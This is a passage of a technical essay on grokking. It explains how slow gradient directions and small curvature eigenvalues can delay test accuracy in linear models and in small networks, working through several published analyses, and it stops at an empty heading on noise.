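# Slow gradient directions and the timing of delayed generalisation

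## Grokking and the speeds of gradient descent

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a machine-learning model answers nearly all of its training examples correctly long before it does well on examples it has not seen. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named and described the effect in *Grokking*, a study of small neural networks that learn arithmetic tables. One explanation of the delay is that gradient descent, the usual procedure for training such networks, makes quick progress in some directions and slow progress in others, and good performance on new examples may require progress in the slow directions.

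The best-known run in that study used division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the count returns to 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock restart after 12. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights (adjustable numbers). It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and it had to infer the missing answers from the ones it was given.

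Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Accuracy only counts the right answers, while loss measures how wrong the answers are. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by this measure the network kept getting worse on the test examples long after it had fitted the training set.

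With plenty of training data, the training and test accuracy curves stayed close together. The long delays appeared near the smallest training sets from which the network could still generalise. On another task, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the table and found that removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median time to reach 99% test accuracy. The time to reach 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

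Grokking here means the gap between the training and test accuracy curves, whatever causes it. The definition leaves out the cause because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, report the same gap in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. The plateau is the period when the model already fits the training set but test accuracy has not yet risen, though older work on neural networks often uses the word for a stall in the training error. The grokking time is the number of steps between reaching a set training accuracy and reaching the same test accuracy. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measure it this way with 99% for both. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, instead counts from the start of training to 90% test accuracy, so step counts from different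 papers need to be compared with care.

### Gradient, curvature and eigenvectors

In a model with only two weights, each pair of values is a point on a map, and the training loss is the height of the ground there. The gradient at a point gives the direction of steepest ascent and its steepness. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, and the length of each step is the steepness times the learning rate, η. The test examples don't influence any step, so whatever improves test accuracy during the plateau must come from the training loss that remains after the model's training answers are already right, or from something outside the loss, such as weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero).

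The simplest case that shows unequal speeds is a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, worked it out for the squared loss. With n training examples, each an input vector x and a desired output y, the loss is

E(w) = (1/2n) Σ (wᵀx − y)²

and its gradient is Rw − q. Here q is the average of y times x, and R is the data covariance, the matrix of average products of input features.

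Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as one moves. For this loss, R is also the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian. (Without the half in front of the sum, the Hessian would be 2R.) The loss surface is a bowl whose axes are the eigenvectors of R. An eigenvector is a vector that keeps its direction when R multiplies it and changes only in length, by a factor called its eigenvalue, h. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the bowl along that axis. Unless all the eigenvalues are equal, the bowl is longer in some directions than in others.

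If two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.001, the eigenvectors are the two weight axes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. Moving the first weight by one unit shifts a typical prediction by about 1, while moving the second by the same amount shifts it by about 0.03. The loss barely changes with the second weight, so the gradient along it is small and gradient descent takes tiny steps in that direction.

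### How long each direction takes

Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss, so that Rw* = q, and let e = w − w* be the error that remains after k steps. One more step gives

e(k+1) = e(k) − ηRe(k) = (I − ηR) e(k)

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Now split the error into its parts along the eigenvectors, with cᵢ for the amount along eigenvector i. R multiplies that part by hᵢ and does nothing else to it, so

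cᵢ(k+1) = (1 − ηhᵢ) cᵢ(k), and hence cᵢ(k) = (1 − ηhᵢ)ᵏ cᵢ(0).

Each part of the error shrinks by its own fixed factor at every step, independently of the others. When ηhᵢ is small, k steps multiply the part along direction i by about exp(−ηhᵢk). That part falls to about 37% of its starting value in 1/(ηhᵢ) steps, which is the time constant of that direction.

With η = 0.1, the time constant is 10 steps in the direction with h = 1 and 10,000 steps in the direction with h = 0.001.

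| Steps | Error left where h = 1 | Error left where h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99% |
| 1,000 | ≈ 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | ≈ 0 | 37% |
| 50,000 | ≈ 0 | 0.7% |

Little of this shows in the loss, which exceeds its minimum by ½ Σ hᵢcᵢ², so each squared error is weighted by its curvature. If both errors start at 1, the slow direction contributes only 0.1% of the excess loss. After 100 steps the excess loss has fallen by 99.9%, but the slow weight has moved only 1% of the way to its optimum. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) describes the same pattern as rapid early progress followed by a long struggle along the small eigenvalues.

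A larger learning rate helps only up to a point. If ηh exceeds 2 in any direction, the error there changes sign at every step and grows, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate for the whole model to 2/h. At η = 1, the fast direction in the example finishes in a single step, but the slow one still has a time constant of 1,000, which is the condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest). Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) make the general point in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that one step size has to work for every direction at once.

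The thousandfold ratio in the example resembles the gap between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps in the division run only because of the numbers chosen here. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss, but a neural network's loss is only roughly quadratic near a minimum, and Lavie and colleagues note that in deep networks the curvature changes during training and varies widely between layers. The division run also used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so 1/(ηh) does not directly give a number of steps for that run. Slow directions that cut across many weights can still survive under Adam, because it evens out speeds only along the individual weight axes.

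### What the explanation requires

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, argue that unequal speeds of this kind can cause grokking. For slow directions to explain the delay in a given model, three things have to be true:

1. The model can fit its training set without the slow directions.
2. Its test accuracy depends on them.
3. They arrive when their eigenvalues predict, after a time proportional to 1/(ηh).

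If the model needs the slow directions even to fit the training set, training and test accuracy rise late and together, which is slow training rather than grokking. Power and colleagues distinguish grokking from an earlier learning curve with a similar shape because the difficulty in that case was with optimisation, not generalisation.

The mathematics of gradient descent does not guarantee that test accuracy depends on the slow directions. That depends on the data, and in ordinary regression one would often expect the opposite. The training inputs vary least along the slow directions, so noise in the desired outputs distorts the fit most there. Goh uses the same formula to explain why early stopping, or ending training early, can improve results on new data. The run ends before gradient descent has had time to fit the noise. For grokking, the slow directions must carry real signal that is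 needed to get the test examples right but not the training examples.

Slow gradient directions can set the timing of generalisation without any grokking. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a linear model in which the test error is a sum over eigenvectors. Each term decays at its own rate, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue governs the final approach. Yet if the weights start at zero, the test error falls steadily from the first step. Even when grokking is clear, slow gradient directions may not explain its timing, because a direction may be learned late for some other reason. If a direction has zero curvature, the factor 1 − ηh equals 1, and gradient descent on the training loss never moves the weights along it.

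To check the timing, one has to vary the eigenvalue, because varying the learning rate η proves little. When the steps are small, gradient descent follows nearly the same path through weight space whatever the value of η, which only determines how many steps the path takes. Halving η would therefore roughly double the grokking time under almost any explanation. If halving the relevant eigenvalue doubles the delay, with the rest of the problem held fixed, that is much better evidence.

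### Four different spectra

Much of the evidence from real networks consists of spectra. A spectrum is the list of sizes of the components that a matrix or signal splits into. Papers on grokking use at least four kinds of spectra and often describe them in the same terms. Only one kind, the eigenvalues of the curvature (or of the data covariance, for a linear model), gives the h in 1/(ηh).

Another is the list of singular values of a layer's gradient matrix. The weights between two layers form a rectangular table, and their gradient is a table of the same shape. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob write this gradient as a sum of simple patterns of change, in which each singular value is the strength of one pattern at the current step. That strength depends on both the curvature and the remaining error, so a weak gradient can mean a slow direction or one that has already converged. The quadratic example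 shows this, even though its gradient is a vector. The gradient along eigenvector i is hᵢcᵢ, so at the start it is 1,000 times larger in the fast direction. The two are equal by about step 66, and at step 100 the gradient is 37 times larger in the slow direction, although neither eigenvalue has changed.

*Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) treats the gradient of a single weight, recorded from step to step, as a signal. A Fourier transform separates the low frequencies, which change slowly over the run, from the high frequencies, which fluctuate quickly. Low frequencies are related to slow directions in that, on a noiseless quadratic loss with a small learning rate, a slow direction produces a slowly changing gradient. But in practice each gradient usually comes from a small random batch of examples, and the batch noise can add quick fluctuations in both flat and steep directions.

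The remaining kind describes recent movement. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, Xu (2026) stacks a window of successive weight updates, for instance ten, as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values. A few large values mean the weights have recently moved along only a few directions. The result depends on the optimizer as well as the loss. Xu distinguishes the window of updates from the displacement of the weights since the start of training and from the weight matrices themselves, calling them "fundamentally different matrices with different spectra".

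It is easy to confuse these with one another. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob call directions with large singular values "high-frequency" when they compare their method with Grokfast, and Manir and Rupa describe Grokfast's low-frequency components as "slow-varying gradient directions". This does little harm as loose description, but a frequency or a singular value of the gradient does not by itself give h, which is needed to predict a time to compare with the grokking time.

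## A solvable example with one slow feature

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob analyse a linear classifier small enough to solve by hand. A single slow direction can keep its test accuracy at zero for thousands of steps after the classifier has fitted its training set. The two input features are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The strong feature, x₁, has variance 1, and the weak feature, x₂, has a small variance ε. The correct label, +1 or −1, is the sign of x₁, so it does not depend on the weak feature.

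The training and test points come from different parts of this cloud. Every training point has |x₁| ≥ s, which keeps it away from the boundary between the two classes. The test points are those where the weak feature is misleading, meaning that x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and |x₂| tan θ > |x₁|, for a chosen angle θ between 0° and 90°. At θ = 45°, the second condition becomes |x₂| > |x₁|. Larger angles also include points where |x₂| is smaller than |x₁|.

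The classifier outputs the sign of μx₁ + νx₂, where μ is the weight on the strong feature x₁ and ν is the weight on the weak feature x₂. If ν is positive and much larger than μ, the weak feature determines every test prediction, and all of them are wrong. The same weights can still classify nearly all the training points correctly, because in the training data x₁ is large and x₂ is typically only about √ε in size.

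### The solved recursion

Training uses the squared loss, with the labels as the desired outputs. For a large training set the data covariance is nearly diagonal, with entries m₂ and ε, where m₂ is the average of x₁² over the training points. The two weights therefore lie along the eigenvectors and evolve separately. Starting from u₁ and u₂, after k steps they are

μ(k) = (1 − ηm₂)ᵏ u₁ + [1 − (1 − ηm₂)ᵏ] m₁/m₂

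ν(k) = (1 − ηε)ᵏ u₂

where m₁ is the average size of x₁ over the training points. With s = 1, m₁ is about 1.53 and m₂ about 2.53, so μ heads for 0.60. At η = 0.1 its time constant is four steps. The weak feature's weight heads for zero, and with ε = 0.001 its time constant is again 10,000 steps.

Theorem 1 of the paper turns these weights into a test error, accurate with high probability when the training set is large:

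E(k) ≈ min(1, arccos r(k) / arccos r)

r(k) = μ(k) / √(μ(k)² + εν(k)²), and r = cos θ / √(cos²θ + ε sin²θ)

The arccosines are the angles of two wedges of points. Stretching the weak feature until it also has variance 1 makes the cloud of points look the same in every direction, so the share of points in a wedge depends only on its angle. The test points fill a wedge of angle arccos r beside the true boundary. The misclassified points fill a wedge of angle arccos r(k) between the true boundary and the classifier's boundary. The test error is the fraction of the first wedge that the second one covers.

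As ν shrinks, the classifier's boundary swings towards the true one. The error stays at 100% until r(k) rises above r, although the text beside the theorem has r(k) falling below it. When ε is small both angles are small too, and the formula reduces to

E(k) ≈ min(1, ν(k) / (μ(k) tan θ)).

This assumes that ν is positive. The theorem contains only ν², but the formula in Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's proof depends on the sign and gives zero test error when ν is negative and μ is positive. The weak feature then pushes every test answer in the correct direction. If the initial weight is equally likely to have either sign, at least half of all runs have no delay.

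### The plateau from large initial weights

The plateau ends when ν(k) has fallen to μ(k) tan θ. If the initial weight u₂ is large, μ has long since settled at m₁/m₂ by then. Writing ν(k) as u₂ exp(−ηεk) and solving for k gives

k* ≈ ln τ / (ηε), with τ = u₂m₂ / (m₁ tan θ).

Here τ is the factor by which the weak feature's initial weight exceeds the level at which the first test answers are correct. The paper's Corollary 1 has the same logarithm divided by ηε, but its τ has tan θ in the numerator, which looks like a mistake. A larger angle allows test points where the weak feature is less misleading, which should shorten the plateau. The paper's appendix also has tan θ in the denominator for a related case. The two versions agree at 45°, where tan θ is 1.

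Take θ = 45°, s = 1, η = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and τ = 10, which corresponds to an initial weight of about 6 on the weak feature. The strong feature's weight starts at zero. The classifier gets more than 99% of its training points right within five steps and misses only about one in 10,000 by step 30, but test accuracy stays at zero until about step 23,000. Halving ε with τ fixed would double that delay, as the slow-direction account predicts.

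The training loss keeps the weights moving during this time because it penalises any output other than exactly +1 or −1, and the weak feature adds scatter to the outputs even when their signs are correct. Once μ has settled, this scatter contributes about 0.018 to a training loss of 0.058, including the factor of one half in the loss. By the end of the plateau, 99% of that contribution has disappeared.

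After the plateau ends at step 23,000, the test error halves about every 6,900 steps. Test accuracy reaches 50% near step 30,000, 90% near step 46,000 and 99% near step 69,000, so the grokking time, measured at 99% accuracy, is about three times as long as the plateau. Accuracy climbs gradually on an ordinary time axis. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob plot it on a logarithmic axis, where the whole climb takes up less than half the width of a factor of ten and looks like a jump. The model explains a delay, but an abrupt rise in real time would need a further cause.

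The delay that a large initial weight can produce is also limited, because if ν is large enough, the weak feature causes errors on the training set too. With these settings, once τ exceeds about 18, the classifier cannot reach 99% training accuracy until ν has partly decayed. Any further increase postpones training and test accuracy equally, so the gap between reaching 99% on the training set and the first correct test answers never exceeds about 29,000 steps.

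### Small initial weights

When τ is below 1, the initial weight on the weak feature is small enough for some test answers to be correct as soon as μ has grown. If μ starts at zero, Theorem 1 gives a wait of roughly ln(1/(1 − τ)) / (ηm₂) steps, which does not depend on ε. This is only a few steps unless τ is very close to 1. From then on, the test error is about τ exp(−ηεk).

Corollary 1 instead gives a plateau of order (1/η) ln(1/(τε)) for small weights. The theorem is safer to use, because the corollary's expression grows without limit as the initial weight shrinks to zero, while a classifier that starts with no weight on the weak feature gets every test point right after one step.

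Small weights do not remove the slow direction, though. They change where the test accuracy curve starts, and the slow decay still governs how it finishes. With the same settings as before:

| τ | Initial weight on x₂ | End of plateau | Test accuracy at step 100 | Step at which it reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1 | 90% | 23,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 50% | 39,000 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 6,900 | 0% | 53,000 |
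| 10 | 6.0 | 23,000 | 0% | 69,000 |

At τ = 0.5 there is hardly any plateau, yet the grokking time at 99% is still 39,000 steps. Someone who recorded only the two threshold times would report a long delay, even though the plotted curves might look like slow improvement instead of grokking.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob compare the theorem with simulations that start from weight vectors with lengths from 1 to 64, and find longer plateaus when the starting vector is longer. The simulations test how the delay depends on the initial weights, but not how it depends on ε, which in this model follows directly from the recursion.

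### Forgetting the initial weights

The least-squares solution gives the weak feature a weight of zero. The strong feature's weight is practically at its final value by step 30, but the weak feature's weight takes 23,000 steps to decay from its arbitrary initial value. So a slow direction can delay generalisation even when it carries no signal, provided that the initial weights leave an error along it and the test points are sensitive to that error.

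The zero is exact only for an infinite training set. In a finite one, chance correlations between the weak feature and the fitting errors leave a small weight on the feature, typically about √(0.08/(nε)) for n training points when s = 1. Even with 100,000 points and ε = 0.001, the weight is about 0.03. If it is positive, test error levels off near 5% however long training continues, and if it is negative, the error falls to zero. The "large n" in the theorem must therefore be large compared with 1/ε.

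The role of initial weights in linear models was already known from *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017), which solved a more general case where a linear model learns from noisy examples generated by another linear model. Along each eigenvector, the weight left to learn and the remaining initial weight shrink by the same exponential factor. Initial weights fade slowly or not at all along the flattest directions, so Advani and Saxe conclude that models with about as many weights as examples, or more, need small initial weights to generalise well.

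Forgetting and learning run at the same rate, so we can't tell them apart by the timing of a delay, but we can by changing the initial weights. Starting the slow weight at zero removes the delay in the two-feature model, whereas a slow direction with something to learn would still be slow. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a different model, which has a weak but useful feature and the same distribution for training and test data. They find that a larger initial weight on that feature shortens the delay.

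Large initial weights can produce grokking in real networks too. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) induces it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by multiplying the initial weights by a constant. This result fits the forgetting account but doesn't rule out other explanations, because larger initial weights can also change how a network's internal features develop.

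### The mismatch between training and test data

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob attribute the delay in their model solely to slow convergence caused by the unequal eigenvalues, and they use this explanation to motivate an optimizer that evens out the convergence speeds. Slow convergence sets the length of the plateau, but whether there is a plateau at all depends on how they chose the data.

At 45° and ε = 0.001, the test rule selects only about 1% of the points in the original Gaussian cloud. Suppose one tested on the whole cloud instead and kept everything else the same. The error would be arctan(√ε ν(k)/μ(k)) / π, which is about 10% once μ has settled and falls to 1% over the same 23,000 steps. Test accuracy would climb from 90% to 99% during what used to be the plateau. That is still a delay compared with the training accuracy, but it is a much milder effect than a classifier stuck at zero.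 (Zero is also well below chance for a two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%.)

The margin s lets the classifier fit the training set early, despite the large weight on the weak feature. If the training points came from the whole cloud, training accuracy would also start near 90% and rise slowly. If the test points had the same margin as the training points, both accuracies would be high within a few steps.

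This kind of mismatch may matter beyond the toy model. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, argue that a shift between the training and test distributions is a key factor in grokking. In one experiment, they built artificial classes with two subclasses each and reduced the number of training examples from some subclasses. This could induce grokking with little tuning, but removing a subclass from training entirely prevented it. They also delayed generalisation on MNIST by changing the mix of handwriting styles in the training set.

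The two-feature model has no training data from the region where it is tested. With s = 1, every training point has |x₁| of at least 1, while at 45° the test points rarely have |x₁| above 0.1. The model can still generalise because a linear rule extends into that region. In the arithmetic experiments of Power and colleagues, by contrast, a random split divided one table into training and test examples. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a small sample can itself create a shift, but the two-feature model gives no reason to expect a random split to select test examples that depend so heavily on a slow direction.

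In Appendix A.3, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob make the training and test distributions match by drawing training points from the misleading region too. They again report a plateau of order 1/(ηε), provided that the angle satisfies a condition and the weak feature's initial weight is large enough compared with the strong one's. But with many samples from the same distribution, training and test accuracy are nearly equal at every step, so any plateau appears in both and is slow training rather than grokking.

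The contrast between a fast and a slow direction also disappears. Every point in the misleading region lies close to the boundary, so both features are small there, and both eigenvalues are of order ε according to the appendix. At 45° they are about 2.5ε and 0.13ε, so the condition number is roughly 19 however small ε is.

The weak feature also becomes informative, because in this region its sign is always the opposite of the label. Its least-squares weight changes from zero to about −0.63/√ε, or −20 when ε = 0.001. Because this value is so far from the starting weight, training lowers the weight quickly. From the same starting weights as in the worked example, both accuracies rise above zero within 1,000 steps. For a fixed initial weight, the time this takes grows in proportion to 1/(η√ε) as ε shrinks, so the appendix's estimate of 1/(ηε) appears to be too long.

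## Few training samples and the smallest eigenvalues

In the two-feature model, one feature had a tiny variance and the test points came from an unusual region. A training set that is not much larger than the number of input features can also cause a delay, even when every feature has the same variance and the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

Suppose there are 900 independent features, each with variance 1. Over all possible examples, no direction in weight space is flatter than any other. In a sample of 1,000 examples, though, some weighted combinations of the features will by chance hardly vary, and gradient descent learns slowly along these directions. New examples vary as much along them as along any others, so any error left in the weights there makes the test predictions worse.

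### One error measured by two covariances

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved this case. A linear "teacher" with fixed random weights T labels random Gaussian inputs, without noise. A linear "student" with weights S starts from its own random values and learns to copy the teacher. If D = S − T is the student's error, then

training loss = DᵀRD and test loss = DᵀD,

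where R is the data covariance of the training set. The test loss has a covariance in the middle too, but for the whole population it is the identity matrix and drops out. So both losses measure the same error. The training loss multiplies each squared part of it by an eigenvalue ν of R, while the test loss counts all parts equally.

Levi and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in the loss, which makes the curvature h = 2ν. After k small steps the part of D along an eigenvector has shrunk by exp(−2ηνk), and its square by exp(−4ηνk). In many dimensions a random starting error spreads almost evenly over the eigenvectors, which gives

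training loss ≈ average of ν exp(−4ηνk)

test loss ≈ average of exp(−4ηνk)

with both averages taken over the eigenvalues of R. With the starting weights that Levi and colleagues use, both losses begin at 1.

### The lower edge of the spectrum

For large random samples, the eigenvalues follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. It depends only on γ, the number of input features per training sample. When γ is below 1, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², with density

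p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πγν),

where ν₋ and ν₊ are the two edges. With ten samples per feature (γ = 0.1) they run from 0.47 to 1.73, so all directions learn at similar speeds. At γ = 0.9 they run from 0.0026 to 3.80, and the condition number is above 1,400. The lower edge reaches zero at γ = 1, which is the interpolation threshold of this model, the point where it has just enough adjustable inputs to fit any labels.

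Few directions are very slow, but they contribute far more to the test loss than to the training loss. At γ = 0.9, about 2.3% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. Before training, the corresponding directions contribute 0.023 to the test loss and only 0.00015 to the training loss.

Levi and colleagues measure accuracy in a regression problem by counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance, which is 0.001 in their main experiments. Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of the tolerance, or 0.00025. (The training and test losses both pass this value smoothly, so the sharp rise in accuracy comes from how correct predictions are counted.) The student can therefore reach 95% accuracy on its training set without learning anything in the slowest 2.3% of directions. On the test set, those directions alone would keep the loss at about ninety times the value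 needed for 95% accuracy.

### The grokking time

Late in training, only the directions near the lower edge still have any error. Both losses then fall at the same rate, in proportion to exp(−4η(1 − √γ)²k), but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √γ)². The grokking time is how long the test loss takes to fall by that factor:

grokking time ≈ ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η(1 − √γ)²)

Near the threshold, the delay grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)², with a logarithmic correction. The formula is accurate only for a very strict tolerance, because it assumes that the slowest directions already dominate when the training accuracy reaches its target. The table compares the formula with the times obtained by evaluating the two loss averages at a tolerance of 0.001, with η = 0.01.

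| γ | Smallest eigenvalue | Grokking time by the formula | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 95% | Grokking time at tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 41 | 273 | 296 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 716 | 725 | 1,156 | 430 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 56,000 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 |

At γ = 0.9 the slowest direction has a time constant of about 19,000 steps. Training accuracy reaches 95% long before that, while many faster directions still contribute to both losses, and the formula overstates the delay nearly threefold. Even at a tolerance near 10⁻¹⁰, its estimate would be about 14% too high. The delay grows steeply towards γ = 1 either way. At γ = 0.1 there is essentially no grokking, since the test curve trails the training curve by less than a tenth of the time either takes.

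In simulations with 1,000 features, Levi and colleagues found that the losses closely followed the predicted curves, with no fitted parameters. Changing the sample size changes the eigenvalues but not the teacher, the student or η, and the delay changes as predicted from the eigenvalues.

Larger initial student weights raise both losses by the same factor. This has the same effect as a stricter tolerance, so it lengthens the delay, as in the two-feature model. The theory also described networks with one hidden layer fairly well, including some with a non-linear (tanh) response. Levi and colleagues extend the theory to these networks by treating the network's overall learning speed as fixed at its initial value, so the extension covers only networks whose internal features barely change.

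Near the threshold, removing 1% of the samples lengthens the delay predicted by the linear model's formula by about 26% at γ = 0.9 and 63% at γ = 0.95. Power and colleagues found a similarly steep increase in their arithmetic experiments, where removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median time to generalise. But their transformer had far more weights than training examples, and it is not clear what would count as its γ, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

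### More features than samples

If γ is above 1, the training examples cannot span weight space, and a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component along the directions they don't span, and the student's weights there keep their random starting values. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/γ, which is one third when γ = 1.5. Weight decay moves the weights along these directions, but towards zero rather than towards the teacher's values.

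The remaining eigenvalues start at (√γ − 1)², which is about 0.05 at γ = 1.5. Very slow directions that still have some curvature therefore occur near the threshold, on both sides of it.

### A weak signal among nuisance features

Levi's teacher spreads its signal evenly over all directions. The October 2026 model of Gning and Dohmatob concentrates it in one weak feature. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the signal feature is αy, with a small amplitude α. It gives away the label completely, but at a small scale. Beside it are d nuisance features with variance 1 that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

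f = uv(αy) + zᵀw,

where z holds the nuisance features and w their weights. The weight on the signal is a product of two trained numbers, u and v, as it would be in a small network with two layers.

The signal's contribution is θ = αuv, so f = θy + zᵀw. The ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ to the length |w| of the nuisance weights. It equals Φ(θ/|w|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

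With n training samples and d below n, the nuisance features can fit a share of about γ = d/n of any labels by chance correlations alone. At first they do just that. Once they have settled, they absorb a share γ of whatever the signal leaves unexplained, and only the remaining 1 − γ is available to push the signal's weight up. If u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, the result is the logistic equation

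dθ/dt = 2α(1 − γ) θ(1 − θ),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The θ on the right comes from the product: the gradient of u is proportional to v and the other way round, so the signal grows slowly while its weights are small. The ratio θ/(1 − θ) grows exponentially with time constant ℓ = 1/(2α(1 − γ)).

The nuisance weights settle at a length of (1 − θ)√(γ/(1 − γ)), so they vanish only as the signal takes over. Setting the test accuracy equal to a target p and solving for the time gives the plateau formula without weight decay:

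T ≈ ℓ [ ln((1 − θ₀)/θ₀) + ln(z_p √(γ/(1 − γ))) ]

Here θ₀ is the starting value of θ, and z_p is the point where Φ equals p, which is 1.645 for p = 95%. Gning and Dohmatob count T from the start of training, but T is close to the grokking time when the model fits the training set almost at once.

With n = 400, d = 360 and α = 0.01, we have γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 500. If θ₀ = 0.1, the model gets about 99.96% of its training labels and about 51% of its test labels right once the nuisance weights have settled. It reaches 95% test accuracy at about t = 1,900, or 3,800 steps at the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob use for gradient descent. At γ = 0.5, the nuisance features could raise training accuracy to only about 89%, so the last part of the rise in training accuracy would also be delayed until the model learned the signal.

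Learning is much faster with the product than with a single weight on the same weak feature. A single weight on a feature of amplitude α has curvature α², so after accounting for the nuisance features its time constant would be 1/(α²(1 − γ)). In this example that is 100,000, compared with 500 for the product. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because u and v must both start at about 3.2 to give θ₀ = 0.1 at such a weak amplitude. The plateau's length is inversely proportional to α only if θ₀ stays fixed. If the starting values of u and v stay fixed instead, a weaker signal also starts from a smaller θ₀, and the logarithm grows.

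Gning and Dohmatob tested the dependence on θ₀ directly. With n = 400 and d = 360, the measured time divided by ℓ increased linearly with ln(1/θ₀), with slope 1, as the formula predicts. Gradient descent gave the same result as the continuous equations. They found similar agreement with 10,000 samples and 8,000 nuisance features.

### When weight decay prevents success

Weight decay of strength λ changes the logistic equation to

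dθ/dt = 2α(1 − γ) θ(1 − β − θ), with β = λ/(α(1 − γ)).

The signal now stops at 1 − β instead of 1, and at zero if β is 1 or more. The same λ reduces a weak signal more because fitting a weak signal takes larger weights. With α = 0.01, for example, u and v must both reach 10 to make θ equal 1.

For 95% test accuracy at γ = 0.9, θ has to reach 0.83, so β must stay below 0.17. With α = 0.01, this means the weight decay λ can be at most about 0.00017. In the experiments with d = 360, a weight decay of 0.001 made β equal to 1, and the model never reached the target accuracy. With the stronger signal α = 0.1, the same weight decay gave β = 0.1, and the model reached the target. Weight decay below the limit still increases the time needed to reach the target. At α = 0.01, λ = 0.0001 and θ₀ = 0.1, the predicted time rises from 1,900 to about 2,500.

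Closer to the threshold, weight decay must be much weaker for the model to reach the target. At d = 395 the nuisance features can fit almost everything, and their weights are about nine times as large as the share of the labels that the signal leaves unfitted. So θ must reach 0.94, and at α = 0.01 the largest tolerable λ is about 0.000008. Gning and Dohmatob found that for a very weak signal at d = 395, weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.00001 was enough to keep the model from reaching the target.

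### Signal or nuisance as the bottleneck

The logistic equation assumes that the nuisance weights adjust much faster than the signal. Their slowest direction is the one at the Marchenko–Pastur edge, where the time constant is 1/(1 − √γ)². (Gning and Dohmatob keep the factor of one half in the loss, so here the curvature is the eigenvalue itself.) At α = 0.01 and n = 400 the comparison is as follows:

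| Nuisance features | γ | Signal time constant | Slowest nuisance time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.90 | 500 | 380 |
| 395 | 0.9875 | 4,000 | 25,000 |

Even with 360 nuisance features, the slowest nuisance direction and the signal take similar amounts of time. With 395, the nuisance direction takes about six times as long. While the signal is still weak, the model puts weight on such directions to fit the labels, and it later has to remove that weight. Test accuracy can therefore stay low after θ is nearly 1, because the remaining nuisance weights outweigh the signal. The factor of six is uncertain because the edge formula describes very large samples. With 400 samples, the smallest eigenvalue varies between draws and usually lies somewhat above the edge.

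Near the threshold, 1 − √γ is about half of 1 − γ, so the nuisance time constant is about 4/(1 − γ)². This is longer than the signal's time constant when α exceeds roughly (1 − γ)/8. A stronger signal makes the nuisance more likely to be the bottleneck because the nuisance has less time to adjust.

Gning and Dohmatob prove a theorem for the threshold itself. Once the signal has reached any fixed level, reaching the test target takes a further (ℓ/2) ln(1/(1 − γ)), because the signal must become nearly perfect before the nuisance weights are small enough. But the theorem applies only when α/(1 − γ)² is small, and at α = 0.01 and d = 395 that ratio is 64. To meet the condition, the signal's amplitude would have to be well below 0.00016, with a time constant above 250,000. They report that their runs at d = 395 without weight decay reached 95% at times consistent with the theorem, but the theorem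 does not guarantee this for α = 0.01.

If d exceeds n, the nuisance features can fit every label by themselves. Once they do, no gradient remains to increase the weight on the signal, so test accuracy stays near chance even though the data contain a feature that reveals the label.

### Noise in the slow directions

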